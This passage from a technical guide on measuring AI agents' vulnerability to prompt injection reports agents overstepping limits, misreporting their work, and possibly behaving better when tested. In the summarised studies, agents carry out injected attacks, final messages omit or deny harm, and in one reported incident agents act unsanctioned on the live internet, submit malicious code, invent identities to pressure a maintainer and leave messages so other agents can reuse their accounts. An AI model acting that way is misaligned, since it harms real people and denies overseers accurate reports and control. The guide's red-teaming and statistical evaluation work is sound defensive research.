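Both studies used a language model to judge what counted as an attempt. Liao and colleagues warn that an injection can mislead such a judge, because the judge reads the same text as the agent. They used a program to score completed attacks. A team with 17 traces can read them itself instead of relying on a language model.

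### Whether newer models still fail

Liao and colleagues later added more recent models to a second test. This test used 50 cases in which the attacks had worked especially often, and the agents had to find the page with the injection themselves. The following table groups the outcomes, which they determined by inspecting the runs.

| Agent | Never reached the attack | Ignored it | Recognised it | Attempted, not completed | Attack succeeded | Runs |
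|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, but for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 reached the attack 70% of the time, tried to follow it in 91% of those cases, and succeeded in 78% of those attempts. Opus 4.6 reached the attack every time, recognised it in half the cases, and carried it out successfully in the rest.

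Newer models failed at fewer of the attacks they attempted. Sonnet 3.7 completed 25 of 32 attempts, Opus 4 24 of 30, Opus 4.5 38 of 39, and Opus 4.6 all 25. Opus 4.5 could carry out the attacks but still rarely recognised them, so its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 83%. The cases were chosen because they were dangerous, and the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. Even so, the models became able to complete attacks before they learned to recognise them, which is a reason to distrust any ASR of zero that depends on the model trying an attack and failing.

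Later models rarely fail for lack of skill either. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious user can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications by giving instructions to an agent. First, a script tried to exploit 44 vulnerabilities by making the necessary calls through the interface that the agent would use. It succeeded in 40 cases, and the other four needed an operation or an input that the interface did not offer. If an agent failed in one of the 40, the interface was therefore not the cause.

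Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol each carried out all 40 attacks at least once in five tries per request. Grok Build with Grok 4.7 carried out 38. The other two failed because of malformed or abandoned tool calls, and it refused neither. Grok Build also completed only 76% of ordinary task attempts, compared with 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex, and made similar execution errors in those runs. When the limits on calls, tokens and time were doubled, it carried out one of the two failed attacks. Yang and colleagues do not rank the agents on a difference of two cases.

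The attacker in that study is the user, so the results are weak evidence of how often these agents would obey an injection. But the results show that current agents can usually finish an attack once they have accepted it.

### Refusal and silence

*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed attacks by cause. The attacks ask an agent to use its owner's resources for somebody else, for example by training an outsider's model on the company's processors. The researchers sent 900 such requests to four models in the OpenClaw harness. They counted a failure as safety blocked if the agent refused or asked for confirmation because of a safety concern. In other failures, the agent did not use the resource but cited no safety concern, or it tried to use the resource and could not.

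| Model | ASR | Safety blocked (share of failures) | Resource not used (share of failures) | Execution failed (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.6% | 50.7% | 41.3% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 50.7% | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | 52.0% | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.0% | 4.8% | 83.3% | 11.3% |

Gemini had the lowest ASR, which would put it first in a security ranking, but it rarely objected. Attacks on it failed in 30.0% of runs, and 4.8% of those failures involved a safety-related response. That is about 1.4% of all its runs, compared with about 5.3% for GPT-5.5. In most of the failed attacks, Gemini did not use the resource. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a lower ASR may reflect weaker execution or a lower tendency to use the resource rather than better protection.

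Failed execution accounted for roughly 1% of runs on three of the four models and 3% on Gemini. These attacks consist of ordinary operations, so they are probably easier to complete than the thefts in Liao and colleagues' tests.

Refusal is the best evidence of resistance among the four outcomes, but it only shows resistance to attacks the agent recognised. Zeng and colleagues also tried a direct version of each attack, which asked for the resource itself or the means to control it. GPT-5.5 gave in to 5.6% of these requests, compared with 89.6% when the attacker only asked it to use the resource on their behalf. A team that tested only the direct requests might have expected the agent to resist requests to use the resource too.

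### The agent's own account

Agents often leave out what went wrong in their final message, so reading that message is a quick but unreliable way to sort runs. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents in which agents had caused harm or served an attacker, and ran current models in the reconstructions. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Many of these incidents involved no attacker, so the proportions may differ for prompt injection, but they are too high to justify recording a run as clean just because the agent reported no problem.

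The opposite error also occurs. Zeng and colleagues needed a separate category for agents that claimed to have done what the attacker wanted when neither the tool logs nor the environment showed it. An attack can also succeed even when the agent finishes the user's task. In the 50-case test by Liao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's agent Operator finished the user's task whenever the attack succeeded, so the user would have received the expected result.

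Wang and colleagues therefore use a program to determine whether harm occurred. After each session, the program inspects the files, database rows, sent mail and network log. The equivalent for model D is to check whether the customer list left the sandbox, whatever the agent wrote about it.

A state check shows what happened but not why. The agent's reasoning is also of limited help. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 164 harmful sessions from two models. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the agent acted, but the agent's text named the hazard in none of the 164. So an agent may have had the relevant information even if its trace doesn't mention it.

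A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model generate the next step five more times, both with the context unchanged and with single edits. One edit removed the attacker's text, and another added a warning about the hazard. They compared the edits with a neutral note of equal length, because any added text might change the model's behavior. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more.

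They treated missing harm in a similar way. In 51 of their 108 reconstructions, none of five current models caused the reported harm. Older or weaker models, used as positive controls, caused it in 23 of these without any change to the test, so the current models had avoided the harm. Another 16 produced harm in later rounds. Three of those only needed more turns, and eight needed a detail of the original product that the incident report had left out. The last 12 never produced harm.

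The team testing model D can use the same method on its nine failed attempts by raising the step limit, correcting the description of a tool the agent misused, and rerunning the affected cases. If harm then appears, the original zeros came from the step limit or the tool description.

### Controls outside the model

A low attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on factors outside the model, such as the user's attention. Operator asks the user to confirm critical actions and warns them when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues tested it on the 50 cases with an attentive user, who stops the attack at such a prompt, and with an inattentive user, who approves everything. The ASR was 10% with the attentive user and 42% with the inattentive one.

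With the attentive user, the checks stopped 33 runs, but the number of successful attacks fell only from 21 to 5. About half of the stopped runs would probably have failed anyway, because the agent would have ignored the injection or never found the page. The number of blocked runs therefore overstates a control's effect, and comparing successful attacks with and without the control gives a better estimate.

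A clumsy agent makes it hard to test a security control, because few attacks get far enough to challenge the control. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, avoids this problem by leaving the agent out. It uses scripts to perform the 12 GitLab attacks from the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues directly, as if the attacker had complete control. The sandbox blocked all 12. This test doesn't measure any model's resistance, but its result will hold for a more capable model as long as the sandbox and its rules stay the same and the attacks take the same form.

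A control can also reduce harm by preventing work in general, much like the defences whose stopped attacks ended without any tool call. When Zeng and colleagues added a safety policy to the agent's standing instructions, the ASR fell from 84.1% to 57.1%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from 90.4% to 64.6%. Their own defence checks the requester's identity against a fixed list of permissions before the agent starts. It lowered the ASR to 23.6% while the agent still completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks, so it mostly blocked attacks without blocking ordinary work.

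### How far incapacity protects

For the tested model in the tested harness, a failed attempt harms nobody, whatever the reason for the failure. Model D did no harm in 25 valid runs, and a company that deploys it unchanged gets whatever protection the model's lack of skill provides. The attempt rate can also exaggerate the danger, because a first click may be harmless and some agents stop after it.

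But this protection is fragile. The errors that spoil an attack also spoil the user's work, as GPT-4o-mini and Grok Build showed, so developers have every reason to fix them. Yang and colleagues warn that an update to an agent may fix an execution failure that had prevented an attack. A capable agent may also make up for the attacker's mistakes. In one of their cases, an attacker who wanted a refund without sending the item back asked Claude Code only to submit a return in an online shop. Claude Code first looked up the order and started the return, and without these two extra calls the attack failed.

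The harness can change as well. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that the damage an agent can do depends on the access its harness provides, and that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for another harness. The paper also distinguishes a missing permission from a missing skill. An agent without write access cannot delete protected files, however capable it becomes, until somebody changes the permission. If an agent has write access but keeps mistyping the command, the files are safe only until a more capable model replaces the current one.

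Greater capability does not always lead to more harm. Opus 4.6 was at least as skilled as Opus 4.5 but had a lower attack success rate, because it recognised half of the attacks. An upgraded model D might likewise refuse the attacker's task in the nine runs where the current model tried it and failed, or it might complete the task in all nine. The team cannot predict which from the current scores of zero. Until it has tested the upgrade, it should treat those nine runs as evidence that the attack can get model D to attempt the task.

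## How high the failure rate can be after zero failures

Model D in the invented matrix did no harm in 25 valid runs. Its true failure rate, the share of harmful runs in an endless series under the same conditions, could still be well above zero, because an agent that fails occasionally will often complete 25 runs without failing. But an agent that failed in half its runs would almost certainly have failed at least once in 25. The number of clean runs therefore sets an upper bound on the rate.

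### The exact bound

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, it completes one run without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a bound, the tester decides how unlikely a clean result would have to be before it is no longer believable, usually 5%, and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so *p* is 1 − 0.549, or about 45%. An agent that fails in 45% of its runs would pass a five-run test one time in twenty, and an agent with a higher failure rate would pass less often. The 45% figure is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound, a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

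| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/*n*) | Example in the invented matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% | |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | One clean cell |
| 17 | 16% | 18% | Model D, runs exposed to the attack |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | Model D, valid runs |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | Model C, all runs |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | |

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper-Pearson interval in *CORE-RL* to test control software whose vendor does not reveal how it works. They reject the more familiar Wald interval, the "plus or minus" margin in many textbooks, because it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. After zero failures that margin is zero, so the Wald interval would put model D's failure rate at exactly 0%, even if the model had been run only once.

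The third column of the table uses the rule of three, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the equation above becomes *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read of operations with no complications, but only when there were more than 30 patients.

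Most cells in agent tests are far smaller than that. With five runs the rule gives 60% instead of 45%, and with fewer than three it gives a probability above 100%. It always errs high, so it won't make a test look better than it was, but it can make five runs seem even less informative than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2002) reports a formula found by trial, 3/(*n* + 1.7), that stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more runs. For five runs it gives 44.8%.

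Published bounds can also differ because testers use different conventions. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, which raises the upper limit for 0/5 to 52%. Jain and colleagues reported 43.4% for a 0/5 cell, which matches an approximation called the Wilson interval. Saban's 2.6% for 140 clean runs matches the two-sided exact interval, and the one-sided bound would be 2.1%. Readers comparing two bounds should check that both are one-sided or both two-sided.

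### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplies the same probability *n* times, so it assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. GS and colleagues meet this assumption by resetting their simulator before every trial and drawing new random disturbances each time. Agent testers can do something similar by starting each run in a new copy of the environment. Runs may still be correlated, for example because they share an attack variant, and 30 correlated runs provide less information than 30 independent ones.

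The bound also applies only to the attacks the testers ran. Model C's 30 runs are spread over six variants, so the 9.5% bound is on its average failure rate across those six. With five runs per variant, the bound for any one variant is still 45%. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) apply the same statistics to attacks that extract secrets from a processor's behaviour. They assume an attacker who keeps to one strategy, and they make no claims about undiscovered attacks. Both restrictions also apply to a bound from an agent test.

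The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is. Li and colleagues explain that a confidence level is the share of all possible sets of runs for which the method gives a correct answer. If many teams tested many agents this way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true rate. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that model D's failure rate is below 11%. Calculating a probability for model D's own rate requires an assumption about how likely different rates were before the test.

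The 11% is an upper bound on model D's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A rate of 1% would fit 25 clean runs much better. GS and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a separate number, and they approve a system only if its upper bound is at or below the highest failure rate the user will tolerate. A company that tolerates 5% would need 59 clean runs, so model D has not yet qualified, although it may well be good enough.

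### Five runs from a set with ten failures

Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show how easily a small sample can miss harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated computer network. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agent that went furthest submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

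The 10 runs are 8.2% of the 122. A random sample of five runs would contain none of them about 65% of the time, and a random sample of 30 would contain none about 5% of the time.

The 8.2% figure combines seven models that behaved very differently. AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5's.

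| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Chance that five runs drawn at random are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | About 86% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | About 65% |

With no failures in 44 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.6%, so the last group's result is not even enough to conclude that those models act this way less often than Sol.

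These rates apply to unusually permissive conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the intended task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. Unlike a prompt injection test, the incident also involved no instructions planted by an attacker.

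The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 65% is still correct because it describes a random draw from a completed list. But five new runs might have been cleaner or much worse, depending on whether they came before or after those messages. AISI noticed the activity because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. A team that recorded only whether the agents solved the challenge could have missed it in all 122 runs.

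### Comparing two possible failure rates

An upper bound rules out very high failure rates but doesn't help a team choose among the rates below it. Often the team has two possibilities in mind, such as that a model is about as vulnerable as its predecessor or that a new defence has made it much safer. The team can then calculate how much better the runs without failures fit one possibility than the other.

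Suppose a run ends in harm with probability *q*₁ if the model is vulnerable and *q*₀ if it is resistant. The probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *q*₁)^*n* in the first case and (1 − *q*₀)^*n* in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

The new odds that the model is vulnerable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If a vulnerable model fails 20% of the time and a safer one fails 2% of the time, five clean runs give a ratio of (0.80/0.98)⁵ = 0.36, so the odds shift toward the safer possibility by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

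| Failure rates compared | Shift toward the lower rate after 0/5 | Shift after 0/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 2% | 2.8 | About 440 |
| 5% and 0.5% | 1.3 | 4 |

In the first comparison, a team that considered both rates equally likely before testing would be 73% sure of the lower one after 0/5 and more than 99% sure after 0/30. In the second comparison, the higher rate is also ten times the lower one, but the team would be only 80% sure after 0/30, because most agents with a failure rate of 5% or less have no failures in five runs, and many have none in 30.

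### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to work out which claims a clean result can support. Other researchers have criticised red-team tests, in which testers attack a system, for being too small and too different from real use. Kaur accepts these criticisms but disagrees with those who conclude from them that the tests are close to worthless. She argues that a clean result can be strong evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones, and that testers can calculate the boundary before they start.

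Her calculations compare a harmful failure rate *p* with an acceptable rate half as high. The tester chooses a factor τ, for example 0.1 if a clean result has to cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth. The number of runs needed is then

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]

or roughly −2 ln τ / *p* when *p* is small. If the rate is ten times lower, the test has to be ten times larger. In the following table, the numbers for 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are Kaur's, and those for 10% follow from the same formulas.

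| Purpose of the clean result | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 13 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut those odds to a tenth | 43 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

False certification is the probability that a model with failure rate *p* passes the test by producing no harm in any of its *n* runs, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability equals 5%. In a cell of 30 runs, a model with a failure rate of 10% has a 4% chance of passing, rising to 21% at a failure rate of 5% and 55% at 2%. The chance that a model which has passed is harmful also depends on how common harmful models were to begin with.

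The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the lowest failure rate for which a clean result on the largest test a team can run is still informative. Kaur sets a maximum of 100,000 prompts and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. The lowest rate is then about 0.0014%, or one harmful answer in 72,000. For rarer harms, she concludes that testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. By the same standard, the lowest rate is about 4.5% for 30 agent runs and 23% for five. A clean five-run cell can't halve the odds of a 10% failure rate against a 5% one, but it can for 30% against 15%.

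How small τ should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result then has to cut those odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 trials at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

Kaur applied these standards to eight published benchmarks with 250 to 2,100 questions each. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep false certification below 5% if the harm rate is 1%, but none is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a harm rate of 1% only 0.5% of the time, but a rate of 0.1% 59% of the time. The harm rates are assumptions, and one of the benchmarks measures whether models refuse harmless requests, so the audit compares the benchmarks' size, not their quality.

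Her argument that clean results are informative applies well to prompt injection, where failure rates are often high. In Rashidi's study, attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 runs against GPT-4o-mini and in none of 20 against Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku also failed 60% of the time, the chance of 20 clean runs would be about one in 90 million. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show that the two agents differ in that test, but an agent with a 10% failure rate would still have 20 clean runs 12% of the time.

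Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output, but she notes that both results point to a lower rate. A model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, and a model with half that rate should produce between two and three. A single harmful output therefore fits the lower rate better, and none fits it better still. A clean test outweighs a failure that points to the higher rate only when that higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the single failure is stronger evidence, by a factor of 26 at 0.01%. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harm, while no number of clean tests can prove that it is incapable.

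These calculations apply only to inputs like those in the test. A test with zero failures limits the failure rate in real use only if we assume that real inputs are similar. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. She points out that this shows only that the prompts differ from ordinary use. They may still be close to what real attackers write, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

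### Tests that cannot tell models apart

A high attack success rate (ASR) on a vulnerable model does not by itself make a test informative. Kaur stresses that *q*₁ and *q*₀ depend on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of resistant ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is resistant by 9. A passive benchmark that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of resistant models, five failed attempts in a row multiply the odds by only 7.6. If it succeeds against 90% of both, failed attempts do not change the odds at all.

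The same is true of an attack that never works. If the wording of variants 1, 2, 4 and 6 in the invented matrix is ineffective, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both zero, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their 80 clean runs are no evidence about resistance either way. A positive control on a vulnerable model gives an estimate of *q*₁. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be resistant. Kaur suggests using its highest plausible value, which understates the strength of a clean result. She also warns that a model may behave better when it infers that it is being tested, in which case the control would overstate how well the procedure detects vulnerability in that model.

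To use the ratio, testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. In a fixed benchmark, each prompt is a trial. When an attacker adapts each try to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the tries depend on one another. By this rule, a battle of up to 15 rounds in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues is one trial, so five battles without a successful attack count as five trials, even if they include 75 rounds.

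Five such battles can still be strong evidence. In one follow-up to the paper-review scenario, Gemini lost 47 of 60 battles, or 78%. If a resistant model would lose 10%, five battles without a loss multiply the odds that a model is resistant, rather than as vulnerable as Gemini, by more than 1,200. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%, because rates between 10% and 78% are also possible.

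When testers sample several responses to each prompt, they can measure either the share of prompts that draw a harmful response or the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

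Kaur calls her mathematics elementary and lists several weaknesses, including the assumed harm rates and the difficulty of estimating *q*₀. Her impossibility result also depends on roughly independent trials. The boundary would move if an adaptive search found rare harms with far fewer attempts than random sampling needs. Kaur considers this possibility the most important open question about her results.

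### Adding what the team already believes

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the test result. This gives a probability that the rate lies below some value, which is what many readers expect from a confidence level.

The beta distribution makes the arithmetic simple. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *n* clean runs it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). When *a* is 1, there is then a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*b* + *n*)). This is the earlier exact bound for *b* + *n* clean runs, so the prior has the same effect as adding *b* clean runs that nobody performed.

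Suppose two members of the invented team look at the same clean cell. The first has no idea what to expect and uses a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The second knows that similar models failed about 5% of the time in earlier tests and uses a Beta(1, 19) prior, whose mean is also 5%.

| Prior (invented) | Average before the test | Average after 0/5 | 95% upper limit after 0/5 | Average after 0/30 | 95% upper limit after 0/30 |
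|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 50% | 14% | 39% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Beta(1, 19), based on earlier tests | 5% | 4% | 12% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

After five runs, one upper limit is more than three times the other. The second tester's limit of 12% comes mostly from the earlier tests, since the new runs lowered the average only from 5% to 4%. After 30 runs, the two limits are much closer.

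No neutral prior avoids this choice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) points out that priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. Beta(½, ½) is another common one, and for 0/5 it gives an average of 8% and an upper limit of 31%. The paper recommends using the information one has and considering the whole resulting distribution, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice when the earlier tests used a similar model, harness and set of attacks. Security teams have more reason for caution than most, because attackers change their methods and a new model may fail in ways its predecessors did not. A team that uses an informative prior should also report the result under a vague one.

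*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when a team combines several probabilities. Suppose an attack succeeds only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has held in all five of its test runs. Multiplying the exact 95% upper bounds on their failure rates gives 45% × 45%, or about 20%. But if both rates were 45%, the chance of ten clean runs would be 0.25%, so the 20% bound is far more pessimistic than its 95% label suggests. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by combining the full distributions of the two failure rates.

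### Harm that sampling does not find

After zero failures, the exact interval always starts at 0%, so the data are compatible with a model that never does harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to raise that lower end by proving that the probability of a harmful answer is at least some positive number, even when ordinary sampling has found none.

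Their method treats all possible answers to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a token with a probability given by the model. An algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, using a direction in the model's internal activations calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless sample answers. When a safety check flags a partial answer as harmful, the algorithm adds that partial answer's probability to a running total and counts all its continuations as harmful too. Because the total includes only harmful text that the search found, it is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, assuming the safety check is right. If the direction is poor, the search finds less and the bound is weaker, but it still holds.

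Nazeri and colleagues evaluated the method on three open models. They describe four experiments, each with one prompt and one model, in which they generated 1,000 tokens for each combination of settings. Random sampling found no harmful answers, and the usual interval ran from 0% to an upper end between 4% and 28%. The new method gave a lower bound above zero in nearly every case, so there was some risk even though sampling had found none. The highest bound was about one in 750,000, for a question about bank robbery, and many were far smaller. These bounds are of little help to a team that needs to know whether the rate is below 5%, because they do not change the upper end of the interval.

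The method also needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which commercial providers rarely give in full. It covers single answers of up to 128 tokens, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. In three of the four experiments, the safety check only looked for listed words. One of the paper's ordinary sampling experiments is easier for an agent tester to copy. With the same model and prompt, the experiment produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound calculated from runs with no failures at one setting may not hold at another.

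## Reading the whole matrix and comparing models

When a team looks at its whole matrix, luck alone can make most of the attacks look harmless and model D look safer than model A. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 120 runs in the invented matrix were valid, including the 30 on model D.

### How many clean cells to expect

If each of the 24 cells had the overall failure rate of 3.3%, a cell of five runs would have no harmful runs with probability (1 − 1/30)⁵, or 84%. The team would then expect about 20 such cells, and it found 21. A model with that failure rate would have no harmful runs out of 30 about 36% of the time. Among four such models, one or two would usually have none, so chance is enough to explain the zeros for C and D.

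The cells may still have different failure rates. Four harmful runs can fall in at most four of the 24 cells, so at least 20 cells had to have none. If three cells had failure rates of 40%, 20% and 20%, and the other 21 could never fail, the matrix could easily look the same. Variant 3 produced three of the four harmful runs, which hints at such a difference. If four harmful runs fell at random among the 120, some variant would get at least three of them about 9% of the time.

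Larger matrices can show whether all cells share a common attack success rate. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a common rate equal to the overall 11.4% would have left about 103 of the 189 cells clean instead of 148. Attackers won 53% of the battles in the other 41 cells, so 11.4% describes neither group. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 155 attacks hidden in skill files and the material around them, and also found that failures followed different patterns depending on risk type, attack method, and the combination of model and harness. A common rate is therefore a useful baseline for judging luck, but a poor default assumption about how agents behave.

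### Is model A worse than model D?

Model A did harm in 3 of 30 runs and model D in none, which makes it tempting to rank D above A. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven if the two models were equally vulnerable. Together they had three harmful runs in 60. The probability that all three fall on model A is

(30/60) × (29/59) × (28/58) = 0.119

and the probability that all three fall on model D is the same. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Against a model with 0/30, another model would need at least 6/30 to get below that threshold, since even 5/30 gives 0.052. But a *p*-value of 0.24 does not show that A and D are equally safe. The two-sided 95% interval for A's failure rate runs from about 2% to 27%, so A could be much worse.

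The test also assumes that the team chose A and D before seeing the results, but the team picked them because they had the most and the fewest harmful runs. Suppose four harmful runs fall at random among four equally vulnerable models. Two models named in advance would differ by three or more harmful runs about 7% of the time, but some pair among the four would differ by that much 19% of the time. The 7% is lower than Fisher's 24% because Fisher's test takes as given that the pair had three harmful runs between them.

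Picking out the worst cell has the same effect. Variant 3 harmed model A in two of five runs. Under the same random scatter, a cell named in advance would have two or more harmful runs less than 1% of the time, but at least one of the 24 cells would have that many 19% of the time. The cell's true rate is therefore probably lower than the observed 40%.

Statisticians usually correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by that number. Four models give six pairwise comparisons, so a *p*-value of 0.24 rises to 1, the maximum. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers this too strict when all models face the same items, because the comparisons then depend on one another. He recommends Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 items, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for that dependence.

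In a Bayesian comparison with a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior for each model, the probability that A is worse than D is 94%. Much of the apparent conflict with Fisher's p-value of 0.24 arises because the p-value counts splits in both directions and the 94% concerns only one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. With those priors, the probability that A is worse than D is 88%. Neither probability accounts for the team having picked A and D as the extremes, and under either prior the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

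*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes declaring a difference between two models only if their intervals do not overlap. The intervals for A and D overlap, so this rule does not establish a difference between them either. The rule is simple and cautious, but it can miss real differences, since two intervals may overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Arawjo therefore prefers an interval for the difference itself.

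### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluators still calculate error bars from the normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this for language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large sample is roughly normally distributed, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average. For a failure rate *p̂* measured in *n* runs, the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

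For model A, this Wald interval is 10% ± 10.7 points, so it starts below zero. The standard method for comparing the models adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root to get the standard error of the difference. Model D's standard error is zero, so all the uncertainty in the difference comes from A. The *p*-value is about 0.07, compared with 0.24 from Fisher's test.

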